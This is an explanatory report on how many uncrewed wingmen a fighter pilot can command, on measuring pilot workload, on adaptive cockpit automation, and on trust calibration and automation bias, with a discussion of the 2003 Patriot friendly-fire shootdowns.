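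Heilemann and colleagues obtained more encouraging results in Munich. After the planning trials described earlier, each of their eight aircrew flew six full missions against ground and air defences, with different mixtures of individual drones and swarms. They completed every mission, and none felt overwhelmed. Missions with a swarm took about as much effort as those without, because the pilot gave orders to the swarm as a single unit. Gangl and colleagues reported that pilots in the group's earlier trials, with up to three drones, had also rated their workload as manageable.

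Conditions were as favourable as in the planning trials, and the autopilot flew the fighter more than 70 per cent of the time. The crews trusted the drones so much that they monitored them very little. Less monitoring would lower workload whether or not the trust was justified, so the ratings might have been quite different if a drone had stopped searching halfway through its area without alerting the crew.

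The Munich group has since tried to measure awareness more directly. In *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness* (Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte, 2025), helicopter pilots assigned tasks to a growing number of drones. They occasionally received a message to look at a particular drone on the map, and an eye tracker timed their response. The median response time was 0.48 seconds with two drones, 0.80 with three, and between 0.54 and 0.75 with four, six and seven.

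The researchers had expected pilots to keep track of five to seven drones, but concluded that awareness appeared to decline beyond two. The evidence for a limit of two is weak because the differences were not statistically significant. The number of drones also rose during the session, so the effect of adding drones can't be separated from the effects of practice and fatigue. The errors are more informative. Pilots sometimes looked first at the wrong drone, often the one they had dealt with most recently. With real wingmen, a pilot making the same mistake could send an order to the wrong aircraft.

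### From three to eight per fighter

Fighter crews in simulators have coped with about three individually directed drones under favourable conditions. Trevithick reports that publicly discussed ratios range from three to eight CCAs per fighter, and that it is not entirely clear how many the US Air Force now expects one person to manage.

He links the figure of three to coverage of Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, and the figure of eight to coverage of Lockheed Martin's technology for the F-35. He cites no workload experiment for either. Such ratios can come from budgeting. Kendall had earlier explained, in March 2023, that the plan for 1,000 CCAs assumed two for each of 200 next-generation fighters and 300 F-35s. That was a budgeting assumption about how many aircraft to buy. A pilot may command fewer wingmen than were bought for the fighter, such as two of three when one is under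 repair.

A manufacturer's figure of eight drones, for example, may mean only that the aircraft's radios and software can handle eight, and the pilot may be able to command fewer.

At a conference on 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey warned of drowning people in data and said that operators in general already faced "a massive cognitive load" that was overwhelming them in real time. He gave no measurements, but he has little reason to exaggerate the difficulty because he is a senior officer in the office that buys the aircraft.

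Cropsey worried more about the amount of data than the number of wingmen. Two wingmen that send the pilot everything they detect could be harder to command than four that report only what affects the plan. He proposed an interface as simple as a phone's, which the Air Force would refine by trial and error in simulation before anyone's life depended on it. The comparison is limited because a phone's owner seldom needs to know what is happening inside it, while a commander may urgently need to know why a wingman has turned away from its target.

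### Would better autonomy remove the limit?

Those who favour high ratios can argue that the limit reflects today's software and will disappear as wingmen improve. The argument depends on four premises:

1. The pilot can leave a more capable wingman alone for longer.
2. A more capable wingman takes up less of the pilot's time when it does need help.
3. The pilot will notice when it needs help.
4. One order can direct a whole group, so extra aircraft add little or no work.

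Good evidence shows that people can leave capable drones alone for a long time when the job is predictable, as the Wing pilots did. In combat, however, a wingman that is working properly may still need new orders because the pilot's plan has changed. When a pilot abandons an attack, every wingman supporting it needs new orders at the same time. Better software can make each wingman quicker to redirect, but it cannot act on a decision the pilot has not yet made.

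It is less certain that each interaction will become shorter, because software tends to solve the easy problems first and leave the hard ones to the pilot. Suppose a drone needs help after every 60 seconds. Nine problems in ten take the pilot 5 seconds and the tenth takes 60, for an average of 10.5. Then an upgrade solves the nine easy ones:

- before: 60/10.5 + 1 = 6.7 drones
- after: 600/60 + 1 = 11 drones

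The drones need help a tenth as often, but the pilot can manage fewer than twice as many. While the pilot works on a hard problem, any other drone that needs help may now have to wait a minute.

The argument is weakest on whether the pilot will notice problems. Operators in Cummings and Mitchell's study overlooked drones in trouble even when the software did most of the work. A wingman can call for help, but only with problems that its software recognises. If it has misread the boundary of its search area, it may report an unfinished search as complete, and the pilot will have no reason to check.

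Group orders are the most promising way to increase the number of wingmen one pilot can command. The exercise at Fort Campbell and the Munich swarms both support this approach, and *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes software that coordinates simulated teams of 200 aircraft. That is evidence about coordination between aircraft, not about how many a busy pilot can supervise. The pilot's workload rises again when members of a group are no longer interchangeable, for example when one is short of fuel and another carries the only working jammer. Perkins found that operators also have more difficulty seeing and correcting one member of a group when they command the group as a whole.

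Better autonomy is likely to raise the number of aircraft a pilot can direct, but by much less in a changing fight than on a routine patrol. Some of the pilot's work will grow with the size of the group, however well the aircraft fly. If the rules require a person to approve every shot, a pilot commanding eight wingmen with two missiles each could face up to 16 separate decisions, some at the same moment.

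## Measuring workload and adapting automation to it

Much of the evidence that pilots can manage three wingmen comes from workload ratings the pilots gave afterwards. *Mental Workload Estimation Based on Physiological Features for Pilot-UAV Teaming Applications* criticises this practice, citing the Munich trials among others, because such ratings give no continuous record of workload. Software that takes over tasks when the pilot is overloaded would need to obtain such a record in a fast jet.

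### What each measure misses

The Apache crews in the 1998 trials filled in the NASA Task Load Index, which covers a whole flight in one set of answers. By the time they answer, pilots remember the early stages less clearly, as Adams (2005) notes in *Empathetic Avionics*. Instantaneous Self-Assessment is quicker, asking for a single rating from 1 to 5 during the flight, but the question interrupts the pilot and the answer may be wrong. Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human limits in next-generation fighter aviation*, cite evidence that military personnel can perform worse while still rating their own situation awareness as adequate.

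A secondary task measures spare capacity more directly. Researchers give the pilot an extra task and measure how much performance on it drops as the flying gets harder. In an experiment by OPL, Rockwell Collins and CogniSens (2017), pilots in an L-29 jet trainer had to keep track of moving spheres while flying manoeuvres that, according to Flying, ranged from a gentle turn to a timed descent with a full circle. The method suits research but not combat, where the extra task would add to the pilot's workload.

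Recording behaviour such as control movements, missed radio calls and slow responses does not add to the pilot's workload. But pilots under pressure tend to keep up their main task and neglect others. Chan and colleagues describe pilots who keep the aircraft under control while losing track of the wider situation, a problem that software monitoring only the flying would not detect.

Signals from the body can be measured continuously without any action from the pilot, but flying a fighter disturbs nearly all of them. Mental effort raises the heart rate and usually makes the intervals between beats more even, but hard turns, heat and breathing under pressure also affect the heart. Eye trackers record blinks, gaze and pupil size, which also changes with the light. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, where tensing the jaw or neck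 can swamp the signal. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines infrared light into the head to measure blood oxygen in the outer brain, but high g drains blood from the head regardless of mental effort.

In *Examining physiological parameters of mental workload in the cockpit*, Hamann, Kneffel and colleagues (2026) compared eight such methods in 14 airline pilots. The pilots held their altitude in an Airbus simulator while setting headings they heard over the audio. At the easiest level, they set each heading immediately. At the hardest, they set the heading from three commands earlier, so they always had to keep several in memory.

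The pilots' own ratings distinguished all four levels of difficulty. The best fNIRS measure distinguished every pair of levels except the two easiest. Heart rate distinguished the two easier levels from the two harder ones and rose by about eight beats a minute from the easiest to the hardest. Eye tracking and skin temperature distinguished none of the levels, although eye tracking may have failed because the task looked the same at every level. Hamann and colleagues question whether the small changes in heart rate would still be detectable under the physical stress of flying a high-performance aircraft.

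Results from fighter pilots are less encouraging. In a study described by Chan and colleagues, 14 experienced F-16 pilots flew a realistic simulator mission. They reported more effort as the mission went on, but brain, heart and skin signals explained only 2.2 per cent of the variation in their ratings. The differences in difficulty were modest, so a harder mission might have produced clearer signals. *Perceived workload and heart rate variability in elite military pilots* describes mixed results from earlier research on heartbeats. Pilots, particularly experienced ones, can report a higher workload without a matching change in the variation in time between heartbeats.

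Readings also differ a great deal between pilots. D’Alessandro, Mackie and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Engagement Profiling of Pilots in High-Speed, High-Threat Scenarios*, recorded the EEG of eight US Army test pilots during 24 simulated helicopter flights and found that individual responses varied widely. Crijnen and van Miltenburg (2022), in *Optimizing Performance Based Training*, found similar differences among four former F-16 pilots, whose readings also varied from one session to another. A detector would therefore need a baseline for each pilot, and perhaps a new one for each day.

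### What makes automation adaptive

Adaptive automation takes over or hands back tasks during flight according to the pilot's state or the situation. If the pilot makes these changes, engineers usually call the automation adaptable. For example, a pilot who switches the flare dispenser from semi-automatic to automatic is using adaptable automation. The automation would be adaptive if the software made the same switch because the pilot had stopped responding to warnings.

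The simplest trigger for adaptive automation is an event. For example, automatic ground collision avoidance, now established in fighters, takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It needs no estimate of the pilot's workload, and engineers can test exactly when it will act. But an event trigger gives the same help to a pilot who is coping well as to one who is overwhelmed.

Software can also calculate workload from a model of the pilot's tasks. Because it has the mission plan, it can predict a busy period minutes ahead and help before the pilot falls behind. The calculation will be wrong if the pilot is doing something outside the plan, or finds a routine task unusually hard after a bad night's sleep.

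Physiological signals could show that a particular pilot is struggling today, but not why. A racing heart may come from fear, a hard turn or three people talking at once, and each calls for different help. *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* nevertheless describes two laboratory experiments in which using EEG to switch a tracking task between manual and automatic control reduced participants' workload. The software had only one task to switch, so it did not have to determine which kind of help the person needed.

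### Britain's Cognitive Cockpit

The Cognitive Cockpit combined all three triggers for a single-seat fast jet. Britain's Defence Evaluation and Research Agency developed it over three years, ending with a demonstration in March 2001. The design drew on an older idea for a "safety net" that would temporarily fly the aircraft if the pilot blacked out or became disoriented. Taylor, Brown and Dickson recall in *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition* (2002) that the need to override the pilot's authority "proved hard to sell". The Cognitive Cockpit therefore let the pilot decide how much the software could do.

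It had three main modules:

- The situation assessment module monitored the aircraft, threats and mission, and recommended actions using rules that specialists had supplied.
- The cognition monitor estimated the pilot's state. Its inputs included the electrical activity of the brain, heart and eyes, along with breathing, skin conductance, skin temperature, gaze and use of the controls. It gave separate estimates for visual load, auditory load, alertness, stress and so on.
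- The tasking interface manager compared both modules' outputs with the mission plan. It then decided what to show the pilot, how insistently to show it, and which tasks to automate.

The cognition monitor also used altitude and g to interpret the pilot's signals. This matters most when a pilot is disoriented without knowing it. Taylor and colleagues expect such a pilot to have a low heart rate and a relaxed EEG because nothing seems wrong to the pilot, so the evidence of danger has to come from the aircraft, such as an unexplained loss of height while the pilot looks down at the map.

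Pilots agreed in advance how far the software could go with each task. The team called these agreements contracts and graded them on a six-level scale, known as PACT (pilot authorisation and control of tasks):

| Level | What the computer may do | What the pilot does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, commanded | Nothing | Performs the whole task |
| 1, at call | Advise when asked | Asks for advice, decides and acts |
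| 2, advisory | Advise without being asked | Accepts or rejects the advice, and acts |
| 3, in support | Advise, then act if authorised | Authorises the action |
| 4, direct support | Act on its own advice unless the pilot objects | Can revoke the action |
| 5, automatic | Perform the whole task | Can interrupt |

Levels 3 and 4 correspond to the fifth and sixth steps on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer acts only if a person approves, or acts unless a person vetoes it in time. Pilots could set the levels before take-off and change them in flight by voice, touch or switches. The software could also change them, but only under rules the pilot had accepted. In one example, chaff release started at level 5 and could drop to 4, 2 or 0 for reasons such as a low supply of chaff.

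Taylor and colleagues illustrate the system with a mission adapted from the one flown in the demonstration. A pilot is heading home from an attack when missiles threaten the aircraft and the chaff fails. He looks down to restart it as a missile approaches. The monitor detects where he is looking, so the software repeats a spoken warning until he acknowledges it. Later, with fuel leaking, he becomes absorbed in choosing a route, leaves several recommended actions undone and starts to lose height.

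The software infers that the pilot's capacity has fallen. It raises the automation level for jamming and flares from 3 to 4, but lowers the level for missile-avoidance manoeuvres from 3 to 2 because the aircraft has little fuel to spare for hard turns. When he asks about the changes, the display gives "reduced pilot capacity" as the reason. The team added the disorientation episode for the paper, so it illustrates the rules and is not a test result.

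The published results are limited. QinetiQ, the company that continued the work, tested six pilots in six ground-attack missions in an F-16-based simulator. Rising mental load triggered higher levels of automation. Principal investigator Blair Dickson told Adams that survivability seemed to have improved, although confirming this would take more trials.

The US Navy adopted the basic design for its own simulator. *The Cognitive Cockpit* (Kollmorgen, Schmorrow and colleagues, 2005) reports that the Navy replaced QinetiQ's sensor system because the hardware was unsupportable and training the system for each individual was too complex. In the Navy's trial, people flew four missions with automated help and four without. Adams reports that interim figures showed a 200 per cent increase in targeting. But the software gave help at random times, so the trial tested how useful the help was, not whether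 the system could detect when a pilot needed it.

Testing the detector would require comparing help triggered by measured overload with the same amount of help given at random. Without that comparison, any improvement in QinetiQ's missions could also have come from having more automation.

### The Munich associate

Brand and Schulte, in Munich, built an associate that estimates workload without heart or brain sensors. *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews* (Brand and Schulte, 2021) describes its use by a two-pilot crew in a simulated transport helicopter. The crew's commander also directed several reconnaissance drones.

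The software contains a model of every task the crew can do. Each task has eight numbers for the mental resources it needs. Six cover spatial and verbal information that the pilot sees, hears or thinks about, and the other two cover responses by hand and by voice. The software infers what each pilot is doing from button presses, control movements, gaze and speech. It then combines the demands of simultaneous tasks and adds a penalty when they compete for the same resource. Reading a map while watching the landing zone therefore scores higher than listening to the radio while watching it.

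The same calculation, applied to planned tasks, forecasts workload over the next few minutes. It also identifies which tasks cause a peak, so the software can relieve the pilot of one of them.

The associate considers helping if the crew has neglected a task, if it predicts a workload peak, or if something sudden happens, such as a system failure. It then escalates only as far as necessary:

1. If the crew is already dealing with the problem and can cope, it stays out of the way.
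2. If the crew has missed the problem but has capacity to solve it, it displays a message and highlights the relevant items.
3. If the extra work would overload the crew, it simplifies the situation, for instance by offering a one-button solution or by automating more of a task.
4. If the crew cannot cope and the risk is high, it performs the task itself and announces this aloud.

In one mission, a heavily loaded helicopter took off as enemy troops approached. The pilot was busy with the climb and the route and had not run the after-take-off checklist, which includes switching on the electronic defences. The associate completed it for him. The pilot rated the associate 6 out of 7 for supporting him, but only 5 for making its strategy clear.

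The researchers discussed 45 interventions in detail with the crews, who were trained military helicopter pilots. The pilots felt supported in 84 per cent of cases and found 87 per cent of the interventions useful. They considered the type of help appropriate in 93 per cent of cases and the timing in 78 per cent. The associate took away too much work in 11 per cent of cases and gave too little support in 14 per cent. In roughly a fifth of cases, the pilots did not clearly understand which type of help they were getting. Brand and Schulte suggest announcing changes in the division of work before they happen.

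Brand and Schulte also report that the associate prevented the loss of the helicopter several times, for example by lowering the landing gear just before touchdown. But they ran no comparison flights without the associate, so it is unclear how many of these errors the crews would have caught themselves. The trial shows that a task model can produce help that pilots mostly consider sensible. A fighter mission would be harder to model because the plan can change completely within seconds of meeting an opponent.

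### Why most alarms can be false

Even a fairly accurate overload detector can be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Suppose a pilot is overloaded 5 per cent of the time and the detector is right 85 per cent of the time, whether or not the pilot is overloaded. Out of 1,000 checks:

- the pilot is overloaded in 50, and the detector raises 0.85 × 50 = 42.5 true alarms
- the pilot is coping in 950, and the detector raises 0.15 × 950 = 142.5 false alarms
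- the share of alarms that are true is 42.5 / (42.5 + 142.5) = 0.23, or 23 per cent

If the detector checked the pilot every 10 seconds, it would raise about 100 alarms in a 90-minute mission, 77 of them false. It would also miss overload at four of the 27 checks where it occurred.

An accuracy of 85 per cent is realistic, perhaps even generous. *Workload analysis of pilot steep turn maneuvers using SR20 aircraft and EEG* lists simulator studies in which EEG achieved between 75 and 86 per cent, although the studies distinguished different sets of mental states. Neuroelectrics' *EEG up in the air again* reports about 70 per cent for telling two levels of load apart. At 70 per cent accuracy, only 11 per cent of the alarms in the example would be true.

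Requiring two alarms in a row would raise the share of alarms that were correct from 23 to 63 per cent, if the errors were independent and the pilot's state did not change between checks. The detector would then catch 72 per cent of overload instead of 85. In practice the errors would not be independent, because a slipped electrode or a long turn could spoil several consecutive readings.

Combining the detector with a task model is more promising. If the software used the detector only in phases when the pilot was overloaded 40 per cent of the time, such as a missile attack, 79 per cent of the alarms would be true. The detector would be no more accurate, but there would be fewer calm moments in which it could raise a false alarm. However, the software would miss overload in phases that were expected to be easy.

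Designers can also limit the harm of a false alarm. With 142.5 false alarms for every 42.5 true ones, intervening is worthwhile on average only if correct help does at least 3.4 times as much good as mistaken help does harm. Dimming less important symbols might meet that threshold, since a pilot who did not need the change would lose little, but taking over the controls in the middle of a fight probably would not. Adams describes a Boeing experiment for drone operators that used the milder approach. When fNIRS readings indicated a high load, a translucent "fog" covered the less urgent items on the screen but left them faintly visible.

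### Sudden changes and unwilling pilots

Giving up or resuming manual control places an extra demand on the pilot, according to *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2013). The pilot has to notice the change and remember what it means. In the Cognitive Cockpit, for example, a pilot who does nothing withholds permission to release flares at level 3 but allows the release at level 4. The software makes such changes when the pilot is busy, so the pilot could miss one and misunderstand what the aircraft is about to do.

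Handing a task back can be even riskier. Miller and Dorneich warn that successful help reduces the signals that triggered it. The software may then return the task while the situation is still as demanding, overload the pilot and take the task away again. One remedy is hysteresis, which means setting a lower threshold for ending help than for starting it. For example, help might start when estimated workload passes 80 on a 100-point scale and end only after workload has stayed below 50 for a minute. The software should also check that the situation has eased, which requires information about the task as well as the pilot.

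Leaving every change to the pilot would avoid unwanted interruptions, but an overloaded pilot may be too busy to ask for help or not realise they need it. The contracts in the Cognitive Cockpit are a reasonable compromise, because the pilot makes the decision on the ground and the software applies it in the air. But like the older associates' permissions, they cover only situations that someone foresaw.

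Even pilots who can override the software may object to the monitoring itself. A record of every lapse in attention could affect a pilot's career if commanders used it to decide who was fit to fly. Chan and colleagues want independent validation before anyone uses a combined readiness score for such decisions. They also give a low readiness rating for safety-critical use to AI that classifies a pilot's state.

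Air forces could start with less intrusive measures. Adams describes software that would compare a pilot's rate of completing a set of tasks with the best rate for that engagement, and show which tasks remain. It would need no sensors on the body and would cost less. Pilots might also accept it more readily, since it would measure only their work, not their state of mind.

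## When pilots rely on an assistant too much or too little

Pilots can misjudge an assistant, either by following its wrong recommendations or by ignoring its good ones. Aircrew have often treated this as a question of who is in command. Taylor and Reising report that aircrew at a 1994 workshop were willing to accept an "electronic crewmember" if it gave them no surprises and they stayed in charge. But a pilot with full authority to overrule an assistant may still not notice that it is wrong.

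### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, commonly defined as the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose (Glenn Taylor, *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, 2022). Reliance is behaviour, such as following advice or leaving a task to the machine without checking its work. A pilot who distrusts an assistant may still rely on it because there is no time to do anything else.

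Trust is calibrated when reliance matches how reliable the system is in the case at hand. Taylor, who worked on the subject at the American company SoarTech, presents a test that compares the assistant's real chance of success (P_auto), the pilot's own chance without it (P_man), and the pilot's estimate of the assistant's chance (P_trust):

- over-trust: P_trust > P_man > P_auto
- under-trust: P_trust < P_man < P_auto

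Suppose a pilot identifies 85 per cent of contacts correctly without help. Over a crowded coast the assistant identifies only 70 per cent correctly, so a pilot who believes it gets 95 per cent right over-trusts it. Over open sea the assistant does get 95 per cent right, so a pilot who still expects 70 per cent because of its performance over the coast under-trusts it. A pilot who expects 99 per cent over open sea is also mistaken, but is still right to leave the job to the assistant because it is more accurate there than the pilot.

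The test assumes that either the pilot or the assistant does the whole job. In practice, the assistant often does the job and the pilot is supposed to check its work. Complacency means checking less than the system's reliability warrants. A pilot who stops looking at the fuel gauge because the assistant monitors fuel is complacent even if the fuel never runs low. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or its silence, instead of checking the evidence. It causes errors of commission, such as attacking a contact that the assistant has labelled hostile even though the contact's transponder reply is friendly, and errors of omission, such as missing a radar because the assistant did not flag it.

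An assistant's mistakes can also lead pilots to rely on it too little. Research has found that, in general, false alarms make people slower to act on a warning, while misses make them less willing to relax when there is none. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) followed up on that research with 68 people in a simulated drone task.

### Why agreement rates mislead

Developers may be tempted to report how often pilots accept an assistant's advice. Suppose it makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right. A pilot accepts 88 of the right ones and 8 of the 10 wrong ones:

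- agreement with the assistant: (88 + 8) / 100 = 96 per cent
- errors caught: 2 / 10 = 20 per cent
- right decisions: 88 + 2 = 90 out of 100

The last figure assumes that the pilot makes the right choice after rejecting wrong advice. The pilot corrected two of the assistant's errors but made two new ones by rejecting good advice, so the result is no better than the assistant's alone. A second pilot accepts the same 88 right recommendations but only 2 of the wrong ones. Agreement falls to 90 per cent, and right decisions rise to 96.

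Agreement also leaves out errors of omission. If the assistant overlooked five threats and the pilot missed them too, agreement would still be 96 per cent, because the assistant gave no advice about them for the pilot to accept or reject.

Testers therefore need to know which recommendations were wrong and count how many of them the pilot caught. They also need many wrong recommendations, because catching 2 out of 10 is statistically compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 3 to 56 per cent.

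### The experiments behind automation bias

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students kept a symbol on a moving target while also watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that told them when to press a button. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The researchers had told the students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map never were.

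| Average per person | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to 100 events | 83.7 | 88.7 |
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 0.18 | 2.44 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | – | 3.92 |

The aid improved the overall score, so refusing to use it would have been a mistake. But the aid alone was right about 88 of the 100 events, and the people using it did barely better than that. Like the pilot in the agreement example, they caught some of its errors but lost about as many points on events where it was right.

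The students estimated that about 82 per cent of the aid's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94. People without the aid scored 84 per cent, so the average student would count as under-trusting by Taylor's test. But these students followed most of the wrong instructions. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges made more errors of both kinds. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for recording whether pilots check an aid's instructions.

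Professional pilots show the same bias as students. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave pilots of airliners with computerised cockpits opportunities to make both kinds of error. Making the pilots accountable for their performance did not significantly help, but those who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Some pilots also falsely remembered seeing evidence, so their accounts of what they checked are unreliable.

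*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it. Complacency arises when other tasks compete for the person's attention, as they would for a pilot directing wingmen.

### Fighter pilots and uncrewed wingmen

In the experiment closest to a mission commander's job, *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025), 14 military pilots and 14 people with almost no flying experience each flew four missions against air defences in an F-16 simulator. They used a tablet to direct four uncrewed wingmen. For each of five tracks, the tablet used the wingmen's combined sensor data to score the confidence that the track was a real target and not a decoy. A score above 80 per cent counted as a recommendation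 to attack. Participants could also open each wingman's sensor data to check the score.

When the scores were misleading, participants followed fewer recommendations, so they did not accept the advice blindly, but they also identified fewer tracks correctly. Access to the raw data was not enough to make up for the bad scores. Average trust was 3.8 out of 5 in missions where the scores were right or started out right, and 2.4 in the others.

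Trust seemed to depend on how a mission began, and it did not change significantly when the scores went from right to wrong partway through, or from wrong to right. A pilot could therefore keep relying on an assistant after conditions have changed, or ignore one that has recovered. This finding needs to be replicated, because the paper's text and its table give different orders of right and wrong scores for two of the four missions. The participants also learned after each decision whether they had been right, which a pilot in combat often would not.

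One unreliable wingman could also make a pilot trust the others less. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes a simulator study by Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and colleagues. Thirteen experienced fighter pilots monitored four wingmen and chose one for a strike. In four of the six scenarios, one wingman was unreliable. The pilots' trust in the other three did not fall significantly, though with only 13 pilots the study could have missed a modest drop. The unreliable wingman did increase the pilots' workload, so distrust takes attention even when it is well calibrated.

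### Measuring trust in a dogfight

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme used dogfighting software to study how to measure, calibrate, increase and predict pilots' trust, according to the agency's *ACE* page. The pilot was to manage the wider battle while the software manoeuvred the aircraft. Test pilots flew an L-29 jet trainer with sensors that recorded their physical responses, according to Aerospace Testing International's *AI-fighter pilot to be tested this year after successful simulations*. Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* (2021) reports that SoarTech developed a way to measure trust and tested a display meant to calibrate it.

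SoarTech's indirect measures of trust included heart rate, skin response, gaze, how often the pilot took over, and how much attention the pilot gave to other tasks. These can be hard to interpret. For example, a pilot may take control because the software seems to be losing, or because they have seen a better shot. Heart rate looks especially weak. Scielzo and Lin found a statistically significant difference in heart rate around moments when participants learned whether a decision had been right, but it was less than a tenth of the normal spread in the readings. They also lost much of their data because the simulator's metal shell blocked the wireless signal.

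The display, which SoarTech built in virtual reality, showed in the pilot's helmet the software's assessment of whether the aircraft was on the offensive or defensive, its chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, and the next hard turn. Pilots found the offensive or defensive status useful, and some wanted to see it only when the aircraft was on the defensive. The chance of winning was difficult to calculate, and the turn warning was not fully working when pilots evaluated it. The software also revised its assessment several times a second, so the team had to slow the display so that people could follow it. Taylor adds that a display meant to calibrate a pilot's trust in the software must sometimes reduce that trust.

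Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested the idea in real flight with partial DARPA funding. Pilots did combat tasks while simulated software appeared to fly the aircraft through live manoeuvres. With a system that helped them divide their attention, they performed better, reported more trust and had a lower workload. The better performance is encouraging, but more trust is an improvement only if the software is reliable enough to justify it. Showing that would require a test in which the software sometimes flew badly.

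### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. On 22 March a battery in Kuwait hit a British Tornado returning to base and killed both crew. On 2 April Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The inquiries support a narrower conclusion than the one writers on military AI often draw, which is that the shootings prove automation bias in combat.

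The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. As the Tornado descended, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The battery sent the aircraft a coded identification request and got no reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

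The battery's operators shot down the aircraft, although the word "autonomous" in accounts of the shooting can suggest that the computer fired by itself. FlightGlobal wrote that the battery was restricted to "autonomous mode", but also that its operators destroyed the aircraft. In the inquiry, "autonomous" meant that the battery was working largely cut off from its headquarters, because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The word is easy to misread because the manufacturer itself describes Patriot as automated with a human override, a description quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

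Other accounts blame the Tornado's transponder. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation emphasised the transponder's failure and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The British inquiry agreed that the transponder had a fault, which the aircrew did not know about, but found that the battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. It also criticised the computer's criteria, the rules of engagement, the crew's training and the planning of flight routes. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told parliament that no single cause was to blame.

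The inquiry came closest to describing automation bias when it discussed training. The Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and gave them little practice in spotting false alarms. This crew relied on the system too much because of that training. If they had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft.

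Strictly speaking, automation bias also requires that the crew had evidence they could have checked but didn't. This crew had very little. The symbol on the screen and the failed identification both came from the Patriot system, and the battery had no data link of its own to show the wider air picture. Narrower criteria, the missing codes or a working data link would have helped more than greater vigilance.

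The F/A-18 case is a weak example of automation bias. Operators at two batteries and a command centre all took the aircraft for a missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), but *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* notes that the published summary does not explain why the batteries did so. The case does illustrate the danger of treating two reports as confirmation when both come from the same type of system and may share the same mistake.

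Patriot performed well against its main targets, ballistic missiles. It destroyed nine Iraqi ones, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, and the Defense Science Board later called it a "substantial success", MIT Technology Review reports. But success against ballistic missiles is no evidence that a system can distinguish an anti-radiation missile from a descending jet. A pilot likewise needs to judge separately how far to trust each of an assistant's functions.

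Drawing on 35 years of work on such systems as an Army psychologist, John Hawley argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017, quoted in Breaking Defense) that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. The crew still presses the button but adds no judgement of its own.

### Remedies for misplaced reliance

The most obvious remedy is to show the assistant's confidence, which can work. Taylor cites a 2006 experiment in which people's trust was better calibrated when a display continuously updated the system's confidence than when it gave a single figure for overall reliability. In another experiment, from 2020, each of four types of cue worked better than none. Its designers recommended showing a cue only when the person's trust needed correcting.

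In the earlier example, suppose the software marks 15 of its 100 recommendations as doubtful, and 8 of the 10 errors are among them. By checking just those 15, the pilot could catch 8 errors instead of 2. The other two would probably get through, because the pilot would have a reason not to check unmarked recommendations. If the confidence scores are wrong, as in half of Scielzo and Lin's comparison, the display directs the pilot to check the wrong recommendations.

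Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation, whether or not it was right. Their participants judged reviews and answered law-school test questions, and had far more time than a pilot would. A pilot reading four words a second would need 4 seconds to read a 16-word explanation. One piece of evidence that could contradict the advice, such as the raw sensor reading, might help a pilot more than a persuasive reason to follow it.

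Whether training helps depends on what it teaches. In a second experiment, Skitka tested 144 students, alone or in pairs. Those with ordinary training followed an average of 3.84 of six wrong instructions. Students told that they must verify every instruction followed 3.31, which was not a significant reduction. Those taught about automation bias and how to avoid it followed 2.59. Neither kind of extra training reduced errors of omission. Working in pairs or seeing the word "Verify" on the screen made no significant difference to either kind of error.

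Experiencing an assistant's failures in training may work better than hearing about them. In 2008 Jennifer Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey trained participants on a simulated process-control task and exposed some of them to rare failures of a decision aid. Those participants later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly. Trainers would have to keep the failures rare and realistic, because an assistant that fails in every exercise would teach pilots to ignore it.

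Debriefing tools could help pilots learn from real flights. MIT Lincoln Laboratory has given the US Air Force's experimental wingman unit a prototype called ARCADE, which lets pilots ask why a wingman acted as it did, much as they would ask a human pilot. It answers from the mission plan and flight data. Using these records would avoid relying on pilots' memories of what they checked. But ARCADE uses language models, which the laboratory acknowledges can produce made-up answers. The laboratory has not reported any effect on how well pilots calibrate their trust. A squadron could also use debriefs to count how many wrong recommendations each pilot caught, at least where recordings show what was really there.

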